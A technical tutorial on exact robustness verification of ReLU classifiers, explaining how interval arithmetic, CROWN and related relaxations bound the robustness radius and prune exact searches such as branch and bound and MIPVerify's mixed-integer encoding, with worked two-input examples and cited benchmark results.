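# Using interval arithmetic and CROWN to speed up exact robustness verification of neural networks

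## The exact verification problem and why it is slow

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. A small change to the input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can switch the class. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Attack programs search for adversarial examples, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better attack may succeed. Given a network, an input and a distance, a neural network verifier tries to prove that no input within that distance gets a different class.

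An exact verifier, also called a complete verifier, always settles this question if it runs long enough, but a single input can take days. Interval arithmetic and CROWN are much faster. Interval arithmetic passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, while CROWN encloses each neuron between two straight lines and carries these back to the input. Both methods give a distance within which the network's answer provably does not change, but it is usually shorter than the true distance. Exact verifiers can use these estimates to skip some of their work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that first place went to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses CROWN-style bounds inside an exhaustive search.

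### The margin and the robustness radius

The networks in question are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to every entry, and then replaces negative values by zero. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With $L$ hidden layers the computation is

$$x^{0}=x,\qquad z^{i+1}=W^{i}x^{i}+b^{i},\qquad x^{i+1}=\max(0,z^{i+1}),\qquad f(x)=W^{L}x^{L}+b^{L}.$$

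A neuron is on when its entry of $z$ is positive and off when it is negative. The output $f(x)$ holds one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Suppose the network correctly puts $x$ in class $y$. The margin against a rival class $j$ is $f_y - f_j$, and the rival wins where the margin falls below zero. The robustness radius is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point where some rival catches up. In the form that Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, use, with the margin written out, it is

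$$\epsilon^{*}(x)=\min_{v}\ \|v\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_y(x+v)-f_j(x+v)\le 0\ \text{ for some } j\neq y.$$

The $\ell_p$ norm defines how distance is measured. For $p=\infty$, distance is the largest absolute change to any single pixel; for $p=2$, it is the straight-line distance; and for $p=1$, it is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

Verifiers face this problem in two forms. One is the yes-or-no question of whether every margin stays positive throughout the ball of fixed radius $r$ around $x$. The competition tasks take this form, each with its own time limit. The other is to compute $\epsilon^{*}$ itself. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a verifier for the yes-or-no question can also find this radius by binary search. Locating a radius between 0 and 0.4 to within 0.001 takes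 nine such questions, and the questions near the true radius tend to be the hard ones.

Tjeng and colleagues also distinguish exact from incomplete verification. An exact verifier checks precisely the set of outputs that the perturbed inputs can produce, while an incomplete verifier checks a larger set that is easier to handle. If the larger set contains no misclassification, the network is robust. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because there may be no real input that produces that output. An exact verifier can also leave the question open if it runs out of time.

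### Why the cases multiply

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) includes a toy network that shows where the difficulty comes from. The network has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons $a=\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ and $b=\max(0,-x_1-x_2)$, and the output $-a-b$. The task is to prove that the output stays above −5, so the margin is the output plus 5. Each neuron can reach 4. If both did so at once, the margin would be −3 and the proof would fail.

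They cannot, because $a$ is on only where $b$ is off. Splitting into cases makes this visible. Where $a$ is on and $b$ is off, the output is $-(x_1+x_2)$, which is never below −4, and the mirror case gives the same figure. The true worst margin is 1 and the property holds. (CROWN's straight lines also give exactly 1 here, with no splitting at all. Interval arithmetic gives −3.)

The same method works on any ReLU network. An activation region is the set of inputs that switch the same neurons on and off. The network is linear within each region, so a linear program can quickly find the smallest margin there. However, $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off states. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that solvers which simply enumerate these cases show this growth in practice as well as in theory, which limits them to very small networks.

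Many neurons never need the split. If the bounds on a neuron's input show that it stays positive throughout the ball, the neuron is stably active and behaves as a linear function. If they show that it stays negative, the neuron is stably inactive and outputs zero. Only unstable neurons, whose bounds allow both states, create cases. Instability therefore depends on the bounds as well as the network, and a tighter bound can make an unstable neuron stable. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same, which makes the networks harder to verify.

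Even a cleverer algorithm almost certainly can't avoid the cases in general, because the problem is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues gave the first proof for ReLU networks. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in that proof and shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Its construction turns a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables into a network with $n$ inputs between 0 and 1. For each input, a pair of ReLUs adds up to $|x_i-\tfrac12|$, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when $x_i$ is 0 or 1. One further ReLU per clause subtracts a positive amount whenever the clause is false. The output can therefore reach $n/2$ exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether one exists is the classic NP-complete problem. The paper also traces the difficulty to finding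 the neurons' states. Given a list of those states, the check is fast, and for a bounded number of ReLUs the whole problem takes only polynomial time.

Other results close off the obvious escapes.

- Settling for an approximate radius does not help in general. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the $\ell_1$ radius, where $n$ is the number of neurons. No cheap bound, CROWN included, can promise to do so on every network.
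- Few inputs and few layers help less than one might hope. A network with $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons has on the order of $n^{Ld}$ activation regions at most. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that going through them all is essentially the best possible worst-case method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that the logical problem above needs exponential time).
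- Hard cases do not depend on delicately tuned weights. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, added random noise to every weight and proved that no exact verifier can then be fast on average for every starting network, again under a standard complexity assumption.

These are all worst-case results, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Still, Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark built on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, where α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. Those timeouts took up close to 35 days of computing without producing an answer. On the worst network, a wide one tested at a radius of 2/255, it timed out on 14.33% of tasks. On the wide network tested on the same kind of images at the larger radius of 8/255, it timed out on only 1.32%, so the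 radius alone does not determine how hard a task is.

### How exact verifiers organise the cases

A general-purpose solver can handle the cases if the problem is written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Each unstable neuron gets a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and linear constraints tie that variable to the neuron's input and output. Stable neurons need no such variable. The solver first lets the on/off variables take fractional values and solves the resulting linear program. It then forces them to 0 or 1 one after another, which produces a search tree. Each node of the tree has its own linear program, which counts as one subproblem.

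Branch and bound, as Bunel and colleagues describe it, is a similar search that uses bounds and splitting rules designed for neural networks. The algorithm splits the problem into branches, either by cutting the range of an input in two or by fixing one unstable neuron as on in one branch and off in the other. For each branch, which is a piece of the input space or a partial list of neuron states, it computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the branch is verified and needs no further splitting. If the bound is negative, the algorithm looks for an adversarial example in the branch and splits the branch again if it finds none. Bunel and colleagues show that MILP solving and Reluplex both fit this scheme, so branch and bound differs from the MILP approach in where the bounds and the splitting rule come from.

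*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, which searches the input space directly by walking through activation regions. It starts in the region that contains $x$ and moves outward. Crossing a face between two regions normally flips a single neuron. The algorithm keeps a queue of the faces it has reached, always crosses the nearest one next, and checks each new region for a decision boundary, the surface where a margin equals zero. It stops when the nearest item left in the queue is a decision boundary, and the distance to that boundary is the robustness radius. Each region is one subproblem, which can require solving many convex programs because the algorithm may have to compute the distance to every face and every rival's boundary. LayerCert, by Lim and colleagues, organises the same walk layer by layer.

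### Bracketing the radius

The distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound on the radius, because the nearest misclassified point is at most that far away. A lower bound of $r$ requires a proof that every margin stays positive within distance $r$. Interval arithmetic or CROWN can sometimes provide this proof, and bisection finds the largest $r$ for which the proof succeeds.

Jordan and colleagues compared a fast lower bound on the robustness radius with exact methods, using a network that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Over 128 images, Fast-Lip, a method by Weng and colleagues that limits how fast the scores can change, proved an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.136 in 0.010 seconds. The exact average was 0.191, which took 0.947 seconds to find with a MILP and 1.300 seconds with GeoCert. Fast-Lip's radius was about 70% of the exact one and took about a hundredth of the time to compute,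 though the network had only 70 hidden neurons.

Suppose an image has a lower bound of 0.136 and an attack has found an adversarial example at 0.25. We already know that the network is robust at radius 0.1 for this image and not robust at radius 0.3. The exact verifier is needed only for radii between 0.136 and 0.25.

The same reasoning applies inside the exact search, where it is called pruning. The radius is the smallest of many distances, one for each subproblem. Once the search has found a misclassified point at distance 0.25, it can skip any subproblem that a bound proves contains no closer one, because that subproblem cannot lower the minimum. When the question concerns a fixed radius, the search can skip any subproblem where a lower bound on the margin is positive. A single bound can also rule out a rival class everywhere in the ball, which eliminates every subproblem that concerns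 only that class.

A warm start uses the lower bound to set where the search begins. No decision boundary lies within 0.136 of the image, so the search can start beyond that distance.

Neither device makes the result less exact, provided the bounds are valid, because the verifier still solves whatever remains exactly. A loose bound only leaves more to solve. An invalid bound can discard the subproblem that contains the nearest adversarial example, and the verifier then reports a radius that is too large. The competition's scoring reflects this danger by awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

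### When a bound pays for itself

Bounds take time too. Suppose a verifier has $N$ subproblems that cost $T$ each, and computes a bound costing $c$ on every one of them before solving it. If the bound removes a fraction $p$, the total time changes from $NT$ to $Nc+(1-p)NT$. The bound pays when

$$c<pT.$$

Solving 1,000 subproblems at 20 milliseconds each takes 20 seconds. If computing a bound takes 2 milliseconds per subproblem and removes 30% of them, the total falls to 2 + 14 = 16 seconds. This bound would break even if it removed only 10%. A tighter bound that takes 8 milliseconds per subproblem and still removes only 30% raises the total to 8 + 14 = 22 seconds, which is slower than using no bound.

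The rule's weakness is that it assumes all subproblems take equally long to solve. A crude bound succeeds most easily where the margin is large, and the exact solver may well have solved those subproblems quickly anyway. If each of the 300 removed subproblems would have taken 5 milliseconds, the bounds save 1.5 seconds but take 2 seconds to compute, so the verifier is slower even though it has almost a third fewer subproblems to solve exactly. $T$ should therefore be the average exact solving time of the subproblems that the bound removes, which is often not the figure that papers report. Without running times, the number of pruned subproblems is little evidence of a speedup.

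The rule can also underestimate the time a bound saves. Pruning a branch near the top of a search tree removes everything below it, and when LayerCert discards a region at an early layer, it also discards all its subregions, so $T$ has to include the descendants in these cases. Tighter bounds can also make the remaining subproblems faster to solve by turning unstable neurons into stable ones, and $p$ does not account for this. Tjeng and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between build time, spent computing bounds, and solve time, spent on the integer program that uses them. A warm start computes its initial bound only once, so it needs a single comparison, between the time to compute that bound and all the search time it saves.

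## How interval arithmetic and CROWN bound the radius

Given a radius $r$, interval arithmetic and CROWN each compute a lower bound on the margin over the ball of radius $r$, and a positive bound certifies $r$. The methods differ in how much information they keep about how neurons' values vary together, which affects how tight the bound is and how long it takes to compute.

A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

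$$z_1=x_1+x_2,\qquad z_2=x_1-x_2,\qquad h_i=\max(0,z_i),\qquad \text{margin}=2-h_1-h_2.$$

There is only one rival class, and the input under test is the origin, where the margin is 2. We measure distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the ball of radius $r$ is the square in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between $-r$ and $r$.

The exact answer is easy to find here. Since $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12(z+|z|)$,

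$$h_1+h_2=x_1+\tfrac12\big(|x_1+x_2|+|x_1-x_2|\big)=x_1+\max(|x_1|,|x_2|).$$

Inside the square, this sum is at most $2r$, and it reaches $2r$ at $(r,0)$. The smallest margin is therefore $2-2r$, which is zero at $r=1$, so the true radius is 1.

### Interval arithmetic

Let $l$ and $u$ be a neuron's lower and upper limits. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre $\mu$ and a half-width $\delta$, which makes the step through a weight matrix short:

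$$\mu=\frac{u+l}{2},\quad \delta=\frac{u-l}{2}\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \mu'=W\mu+b,\quad \delta'=|W|\,\delta.$$

Here $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the entries of $W$, which are needed because each input to a neuron may move in whichever direction changes that neuron's value most. The new limits are $l=\mu'-\delta'$ and $u=\mu'+\delta'$. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the limits after it are $\max(0,l)$ and $\max(0,u)$.

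In the example both inputs have centre 0 and half-width $r$. Each row of $|W|$ is $(1,1)$, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ have centre 0 and half-width $2r$. After the ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie between 0 and $2r$. The worst case for the margin puts both at the top:

$$\text{margin}\ \ge\ 2-2r-2r=2-4r.$$

This is positive for every $r$ below 0.5, so interval arithmetic certifies a radius of 0.5, half the true one.

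Each neuron can reach its upper limit of $2r$, $z_1$ at the corner $(r,r)$ and $z_2$ at $(r,-r)$. No single input reaches both limits, because that would require $x_1=2r$, which lies outside the square. As in Bunel and colleagues' toy network, the bound is loose because it adds two worst cases that cannot happen together.

This error compounds with depth. In a network of ten layers that each use the example's weight matrix, with no ReLUs, every two consecutive layers double each input. The ten layers therefore multiply it by 32, and the true half-width at the end is $32r$. Interval arithmetic doubles the half-width at every layer and gives $1024r$.

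Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this loss of precision by merging the last weight matrix with the margin before applying the limits on the neurons. Suppose a neuron $h$ lies between 0 and 1, the correct class scores $3h+1$ and the rival scores $2h$. Bounding the two scores separately gives a margin of at least $1-2=-1$. Subtracting the formulas first gives $h+1$, which is at least 1. The running example already has this merged form.

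Gowal and colleagues estimate that interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as two forward passes, which is the work of classifying two images. On ordinary networks the bounds are often too loose to use, but when Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep the interval bound small, the bound became tight.

### CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN. It delays the worst case until the end by keeping every neuron as a formula in the neurons before it. For an unstable neuron with limits $l<0<u$, the two enclosing lines are given by

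$$a\,z\ \le\ \max(0,z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin and never rises above the graph for any slope $a$ between 0 and 1. Stable neurons need no enclosure. The same procedure works for tanh, sigmoid and other curved functions, but with different lines.

The bound on the margin then takes four steps.

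1. Find limits $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where a weight is positive, put the neuron's lower line in its place, since a small output hurts the margin. Where a weight is negative, use the upper line.
3. Substitute $z=Wx+b$ to get a linear formula in the previous layer's outputs, and repeat step 2 until only the network's input is left. The result has the form $\text{margin}\ge A x+d$.
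4. Minimise this linear formula over the ball.

The last step needs no search. A linear function on a ball is smallest in the direction opposite to its coefficients, and its minimum is

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le r}(Ax+d)=Ax_0+d-r\,\|A\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The dual norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients for an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector for an $\ell_2$ ball, and the largest absolute coefficient for an $\ell_1$ ball.

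In the example, step 1 gives $l=-2r$ and $u=2r$ for both neurons, the same limits as before. Both neurons have weight $-1$ in the margin, so step 2 uses the upper line for each, which is $\tfrac12 z+r$. Then

$$\text{margin}\ \ge\ 2-\Big(\frac{z_1}{2}+r\Big)-\Big(\frac{z_2}{2}+r\Big)=2-2r-\frac{z_1+z_2}{2}=2-2r-x_1.$$

The $x_2$ terms have cancelled, which interval arithmetic could not achieve because it had already turned $z_1$ and $z_2$ into separate ranges. The coefficients are $(-1,0)$, their absolute sum is 1, and the minimum over the square is $2-3r$. CROWN certifies a radius of 2/3. (The linear formula also confines any misclassified point in the ball to the half-space $x_1\ge 2-2r$, which LayerCert uses to choose where its search starts.)

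The remaining error comes from the upper line. At the point $(r,0)$, both neurons have input $r$ and output $r$, but the line's value there is $1.5r$. Summing over both neurons gives CROWN's bound of $3r$, while the true total is $2r$.

### The lower slope, and why neither method always wins

The example did not use the lower line, but it matters whenever an unstable neuron has a positive weight. Zhang and colleagues choose its slope $a$ to minimize the area between the line $az$ and the ReLU. That area is $\tfrac12 a\,l^2$ to the left of zero and $\tfrac12(1-a)u^2$ to the right. The total is linear in $a$, so it is always smallest at $a=0$ or $a=1$. CROWN takes $a=1$ when $u\ge|l|$ and $a=0$ otherwise.

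Minimizing the area does not guarantee the best bound. Suppose we want a lower bound on $\max(0,z)$, with $z$ between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives 0, which is exact. Slopes 0 and 1 give equal areas here, and the area rule takes slope 1, so CROWN's lower bound is the smallest value of $z$, −1.

Subtracting a multiple of $z$ can change which method gives the tighter bound. In a network, this term can come from another neuron that is active for every input in the region. For $z$ in $[-1,1]$ and any $c$ between 0 and 1, the true minimum of $\max(0,z)-cz$ is 0. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $-c$ because it treats the two terms as independent. CROWN replaces $\max(0,z)$ with a lower line $az$, which gives $-|a-c|$.

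| Quantity, with $z$ in [−1, 1] | True minimum | Interval arithmetic | Slope 1 (CROWN's rule) | Slope ½ (Fast-Lin) | Best slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,z)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | −½ | 0 |
| $\max(0,z)-\tfrac12 z$ | 0 | −½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| $\max(0,z)-z$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | −½ | 0 |

Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues published shortly before CROWN, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, $u/(u-l)$, so a single set of coefficients gives both the upper and the lower bound on each output. Fast-Lin can beat CROWN on a particular quantity, as in the middle row, but it does worse on average. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on 100 test images of handwritten digits from MNIST, using a four-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer. The average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius rose from 0.00823 with Fast-Lin to 0.00997 with CROWN, a gain of 21%, and the time per image rose from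 1.53 to 3.57 seconds. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the gain was 26% and the time rose from 8.98 to 16.66 seconds.

Since all of these bounds are valid, a verifier can compute several and keep the largest. Adding interval arithmetic to a CROWN computation takes almost no extra computation.

### What CROWN costs

CROWN does most of its computation in step 1. The lines for a neuron depend on its limits, and CROWN finds those limits by treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output and running the backward substitution from there. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a total of $O(m^2n^3)$ operations, while two forward passes take about $2mn^2$. With four layers of 1,024 neurons, the first count is around 2,000 times the second, though constant factors and parallel hardware change the ratio of actual running times.

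Several versions of CROWN need less computation. The *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* describe one that substitutes backward through at most $v$ layers and then inserts linear formulas already produced by earlier steps. This lowers the dependence on depth from $m^2$ to $vm$. With $v=1$, the computation becomes a single sweep from input to output, which also needs less memory. Another version takes the hidden neurons' limits from interval arithmetic and runs the backward substitution only for the margin. In the example this still gives 2/3, because the two methods agree on the first layer's limits. In deeper networks, interval arithmetic gives looser limits, which make the lines less accurate and the final bound weaker. If every neuron's lines are horizontal, at the lowest and highest outputs its limits allow, CROWN becomes interval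 arithmetic.

### From a margin bound to a radius

CROWN's formula contains $r$ explicitly only in the last step, but the limits also change with $r$, and so do the lines and coefficients that depend on them. In the example, the bound simplifies to $2-3r$. In a larger network there is no such formula, so both Weng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues find the radius by binary search. They pick a radius, compute all the limits and the margin bound from scratch, and try a larger radius if the bound is positive and a smaller one if it isn't.

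For the example, with a starting range from 0 to 1, the search goes as follows:

| Radius tried | CROWN's margin bound | Next range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | −0.0625 | 0.625 to 0.6875 |

After ten trials the range is narrower than 0.001. The search returns the lower end, where the proof succeeded. With several rival classes, a trial succeeds only if the margin bound for every rival is positive, but the same limits on the hidden neurons apply to all of them.

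The network is robust at 0.75, but CROWN cannot prove it, so the upper end of the range is not an upper bound on the robustness radius. As $r$ grows, the interval bound on the margin never rises, because interval limits only widen, but CROWN's bound can rise because its lower slopes can jump between 0 and 1. The search may therefore return less than the largest provable radius. The returned radius is still valid, because a proof at $r$ covers the whole ball of radius $r$.

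Answering a yes-or-no question about a fixed radius takes only one trial, whereas searching for the radius to three decimal places multiplies the computation needed for the bound by about ten.

### How loose the radii are in practice

Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin on MNIST networks of increasing size, using 100 images per network and one randomly chosen rival class per image. The exact distances come from Reluplex, which could handle only the two smallest networks.

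| Layers × neurons per layer | Fast-Lin | Exact | Best attack | Attack ÷ Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.6 |
| 3 × 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.5 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | – | 0.1291 | 4.2 |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | – | 0.1484 | 6.7 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | – | 0.1303 | 15.8 |

On the small networks, the attack comes within 4% and 19% of the exact distance, so most of the gap between the bounds comes from Fast-Lin's loose lower bound. Nobody knows how much each bound contributes to the gap on the large networks, but the trend with depth suggests that the lower bound is again the main cause. On the four-layer network, the upper bound is still 13 times CROWN's lower bound of 0.00997. An exact verifier that starts from these bounds still has to search nearly all of the distance up to the upper bound.

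### Optimising the slopes

The bounds can be improved by choosing each $a$ in the table of slopes to suit the quantity being bounded. α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues published in 2021, does this by treating the lower slopes as adjustable parameters and using gradient ascent to improve the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop after any step. Each step takes about as much computation as another backward substitution plus the gradient.

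In the two-input example, α-CROWN does not improve the certified radius of 2/3. The bound uses only upper lines, and the limits on a ReLU's input determine its upper line, since any tighter line would cut through the ReLU's graph.

More computation wouldn't improve the bound either if each ReLU is still relaxed separately. The tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU is the triangle between its graph and the upper line, and a linear program can optimise over the triangles of all neurons together. In the example, the triangles allow $h_1=h_2=1.5r$ at the point $(r,0)$, so the linear program also returns $2-3r$. The limits on each ReLU's input, $-2r$ and $2r$, are already exact and can't be tightened.

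*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this ceiling is general. Interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, CROWN and several methods derived from dual optimisation problems all relax each ReLU separately. None of them can give a tighter bound than the linear program over the triangles with the best limits the same relaxation can supply. The paper also proves that taking the Lagrangian dual of the original, unrelaxed problem gives the same value.

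To measure how much fast relaxations could improve before reaching this limit, Salman and colleagues solved the full linear program, using separate linear programs to bound every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. On one adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.1, an attack caused errors on 15.86% of the test images. A fast one-pass relaxation could not rule out errors on 71.34%, and the full linear program reduced this only to 61.59%. A MILP solver given an hour per image reduced it to 34.37%. For normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the lower bounds on the radius were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances an attack found, though the radius experiment covered only ten images per dataset. For networks trained against a relaxation of this family, the gap was less than a factor of 1.5.

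The result limits how much optimising the slopes can tighten an exact verifier's bounds. Once a bound is near that limit, pruning more subproblems requires either splitting neurons into cases, as β-CROWN does inside branch and bound, or using a relaxation that covers several neurons jointly.

### Relaxations that couple neurons

The example shows what a joint relaxation can gain. The identity from the start of the section gives $h_1+h_2\le x_1+r$ throughout the input square. This single linear inequality covers both neurons and yields a margin of at least $2-r-x_1\ge 2-2r$, which is the exact answer. Separate lines for each neuron cannot produce this inequality because they must be valid for the whole square of $(z_1,z_2)$ values allowed by the limits. The pairs that actually occur fill only the diamond $|z_1|+|z_2|\le 2r$, which has half the area of that square.

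The problem is worse for $\ell_2$ balls in many dimensions, because the corners of a box around an $n$-dimensional ball lie $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, call this kind of error geometric loss and distinguish it from functional loss, which arises when the linear bound is not the best one for the chosen set. Over a box, α-CROWN has no functional loss, so all its looseness at a layer is geometric.

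SDP-CROWN, which Chiu and others introduced in 2025, intersects the box with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. It derives the linear bound from a semidefinite program (SDP), an optimisation problem over matrices that can express products of neurons, but computes the bound with a closed formula instead of solving the program. In the two-input example with an $\ell_2$ ball, the pair $(z_1,z_2)$ fills a disc of radius $\sqrt2\,r$. CROWN certifies a radius of $2/(1+\sqrt2)\approx0.83$, while SDP-CROWN certifies the true radius, again 1.

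That disc is a favourable case, because a weight matrix normally turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN has to enclose this in an upright ellipsoid, which can be far too wide in the directions where the tilted one is thin. Affine-image propagation keeps the tilted set by describing it as the image of the previous layer's set under the weight matrix. It also optimises the slope of the linear bound freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes the slope from α-CROWN. The exact condition for a valid bound involves a large dense matrix. Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that compares each diagonal entry with the sizes of the other entries in its row. Checking this condition takes much less computation, especially for convolutional layers, where most entries are zero.

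On a normally trained MNIST network at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.15, α-CROWN proved 3% of the test images robust in 2.3 seconds per image. SDP-CROWN proved 42% in 8.4 seconds, and affine-image propagation proved 69% in 10.1 seconds. An attack showed that at most 98% were robust. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at radius 32/255, the three methods proved 0.5%, 9% and 39.5% robust, in the same order, and the time per image rose from 2.5 to 24.6 seconds.

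When Chiu and colleagues replaced β-CROWN's bound with the new one in branch and bound, the share of images proved robust on the MNIST network rose from 29.5% to 86.5%, and the average time fell from 109 to 27 seconds. Evidently, a bound that takes several times longer to compute can make the whole verifier faster. But these results are for $\ell_2$ perturbations, where boxes do worst. On networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, SDP-CROWN's sets were already nearly tight, so Chiu and colleagues kept those sets and left out the affine image. Without branch and bound, they proved only 2 to 11.5 percentage points more images robust on these networks than SDP-CROWN did.

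For $\ell_\infty$ balls, *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) couples a limited number of pairs of neurons or inputs. It starts from the triangles and adds a variable for the product of each pair, with at most 32 products per hidden layer in the main comparison. Linear inequalities tie each product to the limits of its factors. Another constraint keeps the square of the product variable no larger than the product of the variables that stand for the squares of its two factors. This is a second-order cone constraint, and solvers handle such constraints much faster than one large semidefinite constraint.

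The clearest comparison uses an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons at radius 0.1. A linear relaxation proved 12.31% of the images robust. The second-order cone relaxation proved 52.31% in 0.31 minutes per image, and a full semidefinite relaxation proved 86.15% but needed 329 minutes. The second-order cone relaxation closed a little over half of the gap between the other two in about a thousandth of the semidefinite relaxation's time. Training used a semidefinite regulariser, which probably favours relaxations that contain products.

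The cone relaxation compares less favourably with α,β-CROWN. On convolutional networks trained for provable robustness, the two methods' verified accuracies were mostly within two percentage points of each other. Average times were similar on MNIST, at 43 and 40 seconds, but on CIFAR-10 the cone relaxation took about 305 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 120. Maleki and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on an older 12-gigabyte graphics card with a limit of 120 seconds per property, so its small deficits in accuracy are weak evidence of what it could prove with more resources. The cone relaxation had an advantage in memory. On two MNIST networks at radius 0.15, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory as its list of open branches grew, while the relaxation finished all 300 images. But it proved only about 8% of them robust, while 32% and 34% had withstood the attack on the two networks.

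Such a relaxation takes 43 seconds or more per image, which is too slow for every subproblem of an exact search. It is better suited to a single attempt before the search begins, because success makes the search unnecessary.

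## MIPVerify: tightening bounds before the integer program is solved

MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues released with their paper, writes a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program and solves it exactly with a general-purpose solver. The program needs lower and upper limits on the input of every ReLU. Any valid limits lead to the same answer, but tight ones can make the solver hundreds of times faster, so MIPVerify computes them in stages before the solver starts.

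### Encoding one ReLU

Take a neuron with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and output $h=\max(0,z)$. If the neuron is unstable, the program gets a variable $s$, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and these constraints:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,s,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-s),\qquad s\in\{0,1\}.$$

When $s=0$, the first and third constraints force $h=0$, and the second then requires $z\le 0$. The fourth becomes $h\le z-l$, which holds because $z\ge l$. When $s=1$, the second and fourth force $h=z$, the first requires $z\ge 0$, and the third has no effect. The only output that satisfies all five constraints is therefore $\max(0,z)$. This is called a big-M encoding, after the usual letter for a constant large enough to make a constraint redundant. The constants here are $u$ and $-l$.

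A stable neuron needs only one equation, $h=z$ if it is always on or $h=0$ if it is always off, and no on/off variable.

The solver first works with a relaxed program in which $s$ may take any value between 0 and 1, and loose limits on unstable neurons weaken this program. For a given $z$, the largest $h$ occurs where the two upper constraints meet, at $s=(z-l)/(u-l)$, and lies on CROWN's upper line. The relaxed encoding of a neuron is therefore the triangle from the previous section, with area $\tfrac12|l|\,u$. Doubling both limits quadruples this area. Moving either limit closer to zero reduces it, so tightening can help even when the neuron stays unstable, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out.

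The two-input example from the previous section shows how tighter limits shorten the search. At radius 0.75 the true smallest margin is 0.5, and both neurons have limits of −1.5 and 1.5. The first linear program gives a lower bound of −0.25 on the margin, so the solver has to branch. Switching the first neuron off raises the bound to 0.5, which settles that branch. Switching it on leaves the bound at −0.25, so the solver splits on the second neuron and gets 0.5 on both sides. The proof takes five linear programs. If the limits were −3 and 3, the first program would give −1.75, the solver would have to split both branches, and the proof would take seven programs.

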